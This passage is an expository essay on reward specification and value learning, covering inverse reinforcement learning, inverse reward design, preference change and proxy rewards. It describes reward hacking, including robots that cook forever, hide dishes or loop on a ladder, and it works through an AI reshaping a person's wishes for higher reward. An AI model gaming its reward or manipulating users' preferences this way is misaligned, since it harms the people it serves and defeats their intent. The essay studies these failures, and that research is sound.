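Much of what people value doesn't meet the redundancy condition so easily. A signature and a recording of a friendly conversation may both suggest consent, but neither reveals a threat made in private. A promise can also be broken without leaving any evidence. An AI's model might contain these concepts anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latent variables don't always exist and that, where they do, the agents still have to find out which words refer to them. *A Test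 Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes the research for having too few worked examples and being vague about how the mathematics applies to different kinds of concept.

Another way to test the idea is to compare neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence was an artefact. Wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and so do deeper ones when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about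 a boat, and measured how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, convergence on most overall measures largely disappeared.

Networks still agreed on which items are close to each other. One measure of this is the fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two networks share. Networks that share six of the ten score 0.6, while unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with 1,000 items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. When all the items were connected by the shortest possible set of links, larger networks agreed more on which items to link. The networks agreed much less on how long the links were.

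A reward needs those lengths, or something like them. Two networks may both place a reluctant yes between a refusal and an eager yes, but differ in how much worse they rate it than an eager yes, or in whether they classify it as consent.

The cause of the agreement matters too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and shared data. It used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so the exact figures may be unreliable. If shared data is the main cause, AIs that learn from human writing may well pick up human concepts, but an AI that learns mostly from its own experiments might not. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity between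 two networks' internal structures doesn't settle what those structures represent.

### Values without complete worlds

Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that we shouldn't attach values to complete states of the world. Demski criticizes a view that combines three claims: possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe, utility is a function of these worlds, and a computer could calculate that function. On this view, someone who values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in a list of particles.

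Demski illustrates the alternative with an approach by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which gives values to events, such as "my friend visits", without requiring any event to describe the whole world. The values only have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose you value a visit from your friend at 8 and think it 60 per cent likely. You then realise that your friend might come gladly (45 per cent) or only out of duty (15 per cent). If a glad visit is worth 10 and a dutiful one 2, the probability-weighted average is (4.5 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 8, so you can draw the new distinction without changing your old judgement or saying what a friend is made of. But values of 9 and 5 also average 8, so the formula doesn't determine how you should value the new cases. It also wouldn't determine how an agent that had just discovered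 carbon-14 should value that isotope.

The approach can also handle some preferences that no computer could evaluate from a complete history. Suppose pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No finite stretch of days without a press shows that the button will never be pressed, so a program that waits for the answer may run forever. An agent can still have an expected utility. If it gives a probability of one half to never pressing the button, a quarter to first pressing it on day one, an eighth to day two and so on, its expected utility starts at 0 and falls to −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two.

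A reviewer commenting below the essay objects that its argument depends on the choice of probabilities. If a randomly chosen program determines when someone presses the button, the chance that it is ever pressed can't be computed either. The reviewer also thinks the approach doesn't fully solve the problem of changing ontologies, because it doesn't specify the language in which agents describe events or how they revise their values. The reviewer mentions a rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions and offers a solution with its own drawbacks. Demski replied that the essay had combined three separate points, and that the case for attaching beliefs and values to events doesn't depend on the point about computability.

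That case is fairly strong as a description of how people think, and ordinary reward functions already fit it better than they fit the view Demski attacks. For example, "cup broken on the floor" is an event that leaves out nearly everything else about the universe. But if a person and an AI divide the world into different events, they still need a way to translate between the two sets.

### States that depend on the goal

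All these approaches start with a description of the world and then look for values in it. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) proposes instead that an agent's goals determine which description it uses. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a busy road. Someone who wants to cross should keep track of the pedestrian signal, while someone who wants a taxi should keep track of which cars are taxis and whether they are free.

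The formal definition of a goal, borrowed from Bowling and colleagues, is a ranking of probability distributions over histories. A "telic state" is a set of distributions that the goal ranks as equally good. If you only want to walk to the park, all routes there belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café belong to a different telic state from the rest.

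States built this way can't leave out anything that matters to the goal. If parents want their children to take turns choosing, the states automatically include who chose yesterday. But the designer has to know how everything ranks under the goal before defining any states to reward. The states also aren't guaranteed to be Markov, so standard learning methods may not work on them.

The 2024 paper applies the idea to rats choosing between two wells that delivered sugar water in different amounts and after different delays. The researchers estimated how much weight each rat gave to larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side. The rats gave significantly more weight to amount and delay, but not to side, than simulated rats that chose at random. This shows that the framework can describe behaviour, but not that rats divide up their experience in this way, because the researchers chose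 the three features themselves. Amir and colleagues also acknowledge that they take the possible observations and actions as given, which leaves open where those come from.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, treat building a state as part of what an intelligent agent does. They discuss Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in a well-known philosophical thought experiment, who uses a notebook to find his way to a museum. Writing down the address brings him no immediate reward, but it changes what he can do later. When the agent doesn't have a Markov state, standard algorithms treat the missing information as noise, so they are slow to learn that taking notes is useful. The researchers conclude that agents need another drive besides reward, which they call coherence, meaning a good fit between the agent and its surroundings.

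They suggest expressing this with complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size. When a feature of the environment and the agent's weight for it have the same angle, their product is a real number. If the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is half as large, and the imaginary part represents the agent's confusion. The paper contains no finished algorithm or experiment.

Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that taking notes may well maximise reward in the end, so their argument is about how agents learn, not which values a reward can express. Coherence is also relative to a particular agent, so a kitchen robot that organised its surroundings and concepts to suit itself might work very well but leave its owner unable to find the cups.

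## Can the right reward be written down or learned?

A robot that shares its owner's concepts and can tell willing from reluctant agreement still needs to know how much each state is worth. The owner could write down a number for each state, or the robot could try to learn the numbers from what people do and say.

### How long is a description of human values?

In *Complexity of value*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have no short description. If engineers had to specify an AI's goals completely in advance, and the AI could never observe people again, the specification would have to contain a great deal of data.

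The argument starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Treating one item as a means to another tends to fail once an agent is powerful enough to find alternatives. For example, a weak agent that cares only about happiness might give people a little more freedom because that makes them happier, but a powerful one would get more happiness by making a vast number of brains and setting them to maximum happiness, with no freedom.

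Yudkowsky also argues that if it takes 1,000 bytes to specify worthwhile happiness, we shouldn't expect a clever principle to shorten them, because fewer than one in 2⁷⁹ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990. That figure is for strings picked at random, and human values are the product of evolution and upbringing, so the argument is weaker than it looks. His claim is really that there is no short description anyone could use, since he accepts that a short program might pick out our values by rerunning evolution until something like humanity appeared. Such a program would need an impractical amount of computing power, and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way.

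In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky adds that leaving out one part of human values can ruin the result. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Complexity alone doesn't imply this fragility, since a long cookbook is almost as useful without one of its recipes.

The complexity of human values does predict trouble with new cases. Finding out facts has a simple core, roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That is why minds that evolved to find fruit could go on to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that handles many moral problems well may still get a new one wrong.

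### Values that follow from other values

People seem to manage new cases rather well. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having met the cousin. The cousin presumably values health, and a scorpion threatens it. On this account, most of our values follow from other values and our beliefs about what leads to what:

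V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is what an outcome o is worth for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes x that o makes more or less likely, and Impact is the resulting change in expected value. Suppose Miriam doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, but having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. If a vaccine cuts her chance of flu from 20 to 5 per cent, her expected value rises from −20 to −5, so being vaccinated is worth 15. If she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth nothing. A utility function can record that Miriam values vaccination and health, but not that she values vaccination because of its effect on her health.

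Knowing why people prefer something helps when the world changes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes how American law used to give landowners control of the space above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Limiting the owners' rights did them little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred more control to less could not have worked this out.

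De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. But the formula still needs a value of r for everything people value for its own sake, and those are the things on Frankena's list. The argument therefore accounts for a huge number of everyday values without shortening the list that Yudkowsky relies on.

It does lead to a different prediction. An AI that had learned people's reasons should do well even in strange new cases, as long as they affect familiar ends. It should make mistakes mainly where those ends conflict in new ways or where people have their facts wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who wants to smoke only because they believe it is harmless.

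### Learning values from data

In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building these learned recognisers into more intelligent machines as their reward. Yudkowsky objected, as *Magical Categories* recounts, that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Since then, engineers have trained reward models on people's judgements of whole answers, and language models have learned to discuss ethics sensibly. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett, argues that this progress makes one part of the problem easier than Yudkowsky and colleagues expected. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and anyone could ask it to do so. If so, the complexity of human values means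 engineers have to train an AI on them instead of programming them in, but it doesn't mean the training is hard.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the hard part is getting values into an AI's own preferences, and that predicting human judgements was never the hard part for a superintelligence. Another commenter restated the dispute in terms of how long a message has to be to point to human values. "Ask GPT what's good" is very short and points to roughly human values. Someone replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" does too, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Defenders of Barnett's view answered that a language model built into the AI would have the context and speed that a stranger on the phone lacks.

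Barnett and Yudkowsky could both be right, because Barnett's argument is about whether anyone can find a suitable reward, and Yudkowsky's reply is about whether an AI would come to have the intended aims.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models pick up the values behind people's choices. The researchers showed each model up to 40 choices by a user who always preferred, for example, a harmless option written formally to a fair option written informally. Then they swapped the styles and asked which option the user would choose. The nine models picked the option that matched the user's value in 30 per cent of cases, and the one that matched the style in the rest. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the value raised the figure to only 33 per cent.

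The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The test is also deliberately harsh, because the user's choices fit both explanations perfectly. Forty examples helped no more than five, since no example could distinguish between the two. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that values and style rarely coincide so completely in life, and that the value isn't always the more reasonable guess. But a better model would face the same ambiguity in the data.

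### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside a closely related method from economics. The largest real-world use they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

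A reward can be good enough for recommending routes without being the one people actually have, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. One large family of them comes from potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the formula

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the action a leads from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any number for each state, except that it is 0 for states that end the task.

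Suppose a kitchen has three states: the cup is on the table, in the gripper or in the dishwasher. Let the discount γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 20 when the cup is in the gripper and 0 otherwise.

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, leaving the cup on the table | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the cup up | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Put it in the dishwasher | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

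The two rewards rank all policies in the same order, even though the second gives a positive reward for picking up the cup and a negative one for delivering it. Picking up the cup and delivering it has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first reward and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under the second. Picking it up and putting it back has a return of 0 under both. The rankings match because all the potentials except the starting state's cancel along every history.

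Which reward we infer doesn't matter in this kitchen, but it can matter if the robot moves to another house. Suppose we attach the second column to the robot's actions and use it in a house where the cups are slippery, so that half of all attempts to pick one up fail. The robot gets 18 for each attempt, successful or not. Its expected return is 24.5 if it delivers the cup as soon as it has a grip, but 62.1 if it always puts the cup back so that it can pick it up again. The robot therefore keeps putting the cup back, and the cup never reaches the dishwasher.

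According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), observing more behaviour in one environment never removes this ambiguity for rewards on states and actions. But suppose the reward depends on states alone, and people choose better actions more often than worse ones, by a rule we know. Their behaviour then determines the reward up to an added constant, provided that only constant potentials change it by the same amount for every action in a state.

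The three-state kitchen passes this test. When the cup is on the table, the robot can leave it there or pick it up, so such a potential would have to be equal for the table and the gripper. When the cup is in the gripper, the robot can put it on the table or in the dishwasher, so the potential would have to be equal for those too. As in the NumPy example, restricting rewards to states makes them easier to infer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that watching people in several environments also helps.

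### The reward and the planner

Inferring a reward from behaviour assumes that we know how people's wants lead to their actions. Most methods treat people as rational apart from some random noise. But people are impatient and averse to risk in systematic ways, and Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will ever capture everything about human behaviour. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

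Observation alone isn't enough to learn both how people plan and what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. They assume that an AI already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so collecting more behaviour can't help.

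For example, take someone who smokes and says they want to stop. All of these pairs fit everything the person does:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They smoke because they want to, and never make mistakes |
| Perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate smoking, and everything else they do |
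| Indifferent, producing the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Biased in the usual human ways | Mostly health, with something for pleasure | They want to stop but give in to cravings |

Most people would pick the last row. In fact, any reward whatsoever fits, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, favours the wrong rows here. Every pair must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy. The first three contain almost nothing else, since a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy. The last one must also specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants. If the policy takes a million bits, the first three might each take a hundred more, and the last one many thousands more.

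Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the last pair is longer. They say judgements about rationality contain a lot of detail that behaviour doesn't settle, because these judgements differ between cultures, between individuals and even with the order in which questions are asked. They also point out that thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a simple rule.

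A second argument doesn't depend on that. Take the reasonable pair and reverse both parts, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives and the reward has the opposite sign. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. How much longer depends on the programming language, since engineers often write costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and neither kind of program is naturally shorter. The small difference in length is therefore not good evidence against the reversed pair, even though ten extra bits would make an explanation about a thousand times less likely if each bit halves its probability. We can't use simplicity to determine whether a number in someone's head is a reward or a cost, and counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

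### What observation cannot supply

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they are partly about what counts as a mistake. An AI would also need normative assumptions to make these judgments.

One possible assumption is that people are close to rational. An AI could start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit what people do. This rules out the anti-rational smoker. But if the planner has to stay too close to rationality, the AI will mistake a lifelong habit for something the person wants, and if there is no limit on the adjustment, the earlier ambiguity returns. Skalse and Abate report that one attempt to learn people's biases, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, ran into serious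 practical difficulties.

Another approach is to look inside the person. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's reasoning in her brain, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But someone would have to determine which brain activity represents the cards, which is the translation problem again.

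A third is to believe people when they say that something was a mistake. This rule is short enough to write down, and people produce a huge amount of such evidence. If the smoker says they want to stop, that counts against the first row of the table. The objection is that such statements are also behaviour and have their own biases. People overlook their own biases, and they give different accounts of what they value depending on the order of the questions.

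These objections show that someone has to choose the assumptions used to learn values, and that a wrong choice can go unnoticed because a wrong pair of planner and reward may predict behaviour perfectly. They don't show that learning values is hopeless, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't think it is.

### The stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward has also done something that needs interpreting. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the written reward as a clue to the true one. It assumes that the designer picked a reward that led to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind:

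P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces there).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. The robot uses the formula to work out which true rewards are plausible.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", the designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass, but hasn't thought about lava because none of the designer's maps contained any. The written reward is therefore as consistent with a true reward that heavily penalises lava as with one that ignores it. The robot chooses a route that does well even under the worst plausible reward. In simulations, robots that took the written reward literally drove through lava, while those using inverse reward design largely avoided it. However, the same caution would keep a robot away from a new surface that was better than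 dirt. The method also depends on the robot noticing that the lava is new.

In an assistance game, the person can help the robot learn what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 and showed that the most helpful demonstration isn't always what the person would do alone. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

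If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 more, which brings the total value to 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that they hardly care which it makes. It then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. So the person should make one of each, even though it is worth 0.02 less at first, because of what the robot will infer. This works only if the robot and the person interpret each other correctly. A person who hadn't thought about what the robot would infer would make two staples.

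The way people arrange their surroundings is also evidence of what they value. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) had an agent assume that someone had been acting in a room for some time before the agent arrived, and then infer which rewards would make the room's present state likely. Suppose the shortest way across a room goes through a vase, and someone who didn't care about the vase would go that way on half of all days. The chance of the vase surviving ten days would then be 1 in 1,024, so if it is still standing, the person very probably does care about it.

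In one test, the agent's only instruction was to reach a door. It saw that a vase was intact and inferred that it should go round the vase. When the vase stood where nobody would have walked, its survival was no evidence that people had taken care to avoid it, and the agent broke it.

All three methods use evidence that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores. But each needs a model of how people produce that evidence, so each relies on normative assumptions about designers, helpers or the people who live in a house.

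### When values change

The methods so far look for one fixed set of values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, reports that most alignment research doesn't define values and uses people's preferences instead. Sotala objects that treating a preference as a rule for choosing between options doesn't explain how someone's values might develop.

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) model changing preferences by making the person's current reward function part of the state, so it can change, including through an AI's actions. A reward over states can then easily include what the person wants at the moment. But the AI can also reach a better state by changing what the person wants.

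Suppose an app recommends either gardening videos or something new every month for a year. The user gives gardening 5 points a month. They give the new thing 1 point in the first month, but then they change and give it 9 points a month.

| Whose ratings count | Gardening | Something new |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 12 × 5 = 60 | 1 + 11 × 9 = 100 |
| The user's at the start | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 1 = 12 |
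| The user's at the end | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 9 = 108 |

If the new thing is violin lessons, the first and third rows seem right, and an app that followed the second row would never let anyone acquire a taste for something new. If it is conspiracy theories, the second row seems right. The numbers are the same, so no formula that uses only these numbers can be right about both. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked harmful influence on people or was too cautious.

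An AI that is trying to learn what people already want may still have a reason to steer them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the product. In their model, an AI can use much more drastic methods, and it can prefer to override someone's wishes even when it considers the new wishes very unlikely to be genuine.

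Suppose satisfying a person's present wishes yields a reward of 0.2 a day. The AI could change the person so that they have a new wish, so easy to satisfy that it yields 1 a day, while still achieving 0.19 by the old standard. If the AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the new wish is the one that counts, changing the person has an expected reward of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.23 a day, which is more than the 0.2 for leaving them alone.

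Armstrong and Mindermann suggest detecting such cases by checking whether an AI's action leads people to behave in ways that are bad by their original reward. But by this definition, an AI also overrides people's wishes if it leaves them less than perfectly rational when it could have corrected them. An AI designed to avoid overriding people's wishes would then have a reason to take over the decisions of anyone who makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include anything like mental integrity or self-determination.

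## How much is lost when the reward is only nearly right?

Every way of writing or learning a reward leaves some error, which often hardly matters. If a broken cup is worth −21 to its owner and the reward for it is −20, the robot still carries cups slowly. But an error of a few points can also make the worst possible policy score highest.

### The robot that never serves dinner

Suppose the owner of a household robot loves dinner parties. Ordinary days are worth 0. On each of them, the robot invites the owner's friends, who are all free about one day in fifty. When they are all free, the robot spends the next day cooking, which is worth −1 because of the noise and mess. The party is the day after and is worth 100, and then ordinary days resume. On any cooking day, the robot can also postpone the party by a day and cook again.

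This is a household version of the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). A robot that never puts dinner off has, on average, 50 ordinary days, one cooking day and one party in every 52 days. Its average reward is 99/52, or about 1.90 a day, which is the highest possible. A robot that cooks forever gets the lowest possible average, −1 a day.

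Now suppose the reward also gives the robot a little credit for being on the way to a party. The value column shows how much more reward the robot can expect starting from each state than starting from an ordinary day. This proxy reward is 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | −1 | 95.2 | 3.8 |
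| Dinner party | 100 | 98.1 | 99.9 |

Every proxy reward is within 5 points of the true one. But under the proxy, serving dinner promptly earns (3.8 + 99.9)/52 = 1.99 a day, while cooking forever earns 3.8. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore cooks forever, and the owner gets −1 a day.

With these numbers, the robot falls into the trap once value makes up more than about 3 per cent of the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, is enough if the party is sufficiently valuable and rare. For a share of 1 per cent, the proof in the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) covers every case where friends are free less than one day in 300 and a party is worth more than 90,000.

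The proxy does harm here because the robot can't often visit the state with the high reward, but can stay indefinitely in another state that has a low reward and a high value. If friends were free every other day, the same proxy would do no harm, because prompt dinners would earn about 26 a day.

Potential shaping can reward progress without creating a trap. The robot would gain 3.8 when it started cooking and lose 3.8 when it stopped, so it would get no bonus for another day of cooking.

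### How reward learning confuses means with ends

Designers sometimes reward progress towards a goal to speed up learning. The boat that circled in a lagoon was collecting points for targets that were meant to lead it round the course. A learned reward can also unintentionally reward progress instead of the goal, because people's choices depend on what they expect to happen next. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy.

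When people compare short clips of behaviour in RLHF, the learning program usually assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where a clip ends:

how good a clip seems = sum of the rewards before its last state + value of its last state.

The owner might compare two one-step clips that both start on an ordinary day. One ends with the robot cooking and the other with a second ordinary day. The owner picks the cooking clip because a party is coming. The program ignores everything after the clip, so it can fit the choice only by giving cooking a high reward.

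If all the comparisons are of this one-step kind and they connect all the states, with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Under this learned reward, cooking forever earns 95.2 a day and prompt dinners earn 3.7. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, which the researchers also expect to cause severe misalignment. More comparisons don't help, since the program already predicts the owner's choices perfectly.

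The best evidence outside the mathematics comes from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to use a ladder to fetch a key, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while it climbed. The other examples are hypothetical, such as an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that might have a patient repeatedly resist an urge for one minute, but never move on to the longer periods that could cure the patient and end the therapy.

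The theorem about small shares covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also doubt that real learned rewards are ever an exact mixture of reward and value, though they expect people's anticipation of the future to affect those rewards heavily.

### Rewards that leave something out

A reward can also omit something people care about. Suppose a robot has ten hours a day to divide between cleaning and keeping an elderly owner company. Each extra hour of either does the owner less good than the one before, which we can represent by adding the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each. The proxy reward counts only the cleaning.

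| Hours of cleaning | Hours of company | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The owner benefits at first because the house was dirty. After five hours of cleaning, each further increase in the proxy lowers true utility, because the owner loses more in company than they gain in cleanliness. True utility can fall without limit, even though the proxy never rises above 2.31.

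Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens with every proxy that omits something, whatever method the robot uses to optimise it, under these conditions:

- People always prefer more of each thing they value, but resources are limited.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing benefits or rising costs can ensure this.
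- At least one of the omitted things can fall far enough to outweigh any gains.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Because of the third condition, the theorem doesn't apply when something else, such as a law or a visiting relative, prevents the omitted thing from running out. For example, if the robot had to spend at least an hour a day with the owner, it would stop at the third row of the table, where the owner is no worse off than at the start.

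Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but reward only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, users and designers together eventually end up worse off than they started.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Perhaps a designer could find a proxy whose errors are always harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no policy change raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. An unhackable proxy may still rank two policies equally when the true reward doesn't.

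In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A higher proxy return means the robot cleans at least one more rewarded room, which adds at least 1 to the true return, while skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

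The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomise, because a policy can then score higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Cleaning the attic on half of all days and never cleaning the kitchen scores 0.5 on both. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 40 per cent of days scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards makes every policy equally good. Otherwise, some small change in how often the robot takes each action in each state raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, because both returns are linear in those frequencies. A robot that can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction can make that change. Restricting the robot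 to policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or almost deterministic, doesn't help, because it can still make small adjustments.

If the robot has a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite MDP, small adjustments aren't possible, and there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward. Some infinite sets of policies also allow one. But recognising such a proxy takes detailed knowledge of the true reward. Equal rewards for all three rooms are safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal rewards wrongly rank the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

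This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if it underrates only policies that training would never find. A robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that its reward ignores climate change. Hackable proxies also don't always lead to bad behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and reward hacking means doing worse than that base policy on the true reward.

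### Small errors on average

Engineers usually check a learned reward by its average error on data similar to its training data. This average can be low even when the error in a rare case is large. Suppose the correct reward for a kitchen robot is 10 for washing dirty dishes and −10 for hiding them in a cupboard. The learned reward is exact for everything except hiding the dishes, where it is 12. If hiding them appears in one clip in a thousand, the average error is only 22/1,000 = 0.022. But a robot trained on this reward will learn to hide the dishes routinely, because hiding them earns more than washing them.

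Fluri and colleagues (2025) study this problem using normalised regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. If no policy is worse than hiding the dishes, the robot's normalised regret is 1, the highest possible.

High regret doesn't always mean harm. A robot that hosts half as many dinner parties as it could has regret, but its owner may still be delighted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes measuring loss from a baseline instead, which is how things would go without the agent. Breaking a vase also falls below that baseline, so the paper adds a second reference point to distinguish disasters from minor harm. This is the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a random arrangement of blocks in a computer game where players build cities.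 If the baseline is worth 8 and the unrelated world is worth 0, an agent that brings the value down to 4 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when language models optimise a learned reward too hard. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could calculate the "true" reward of any answer, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which is 0 if a model answers exactly as it did before optimisation and grows as the model gives answers it would rarely have given before. The true reward first rose with the square root of the divergence and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

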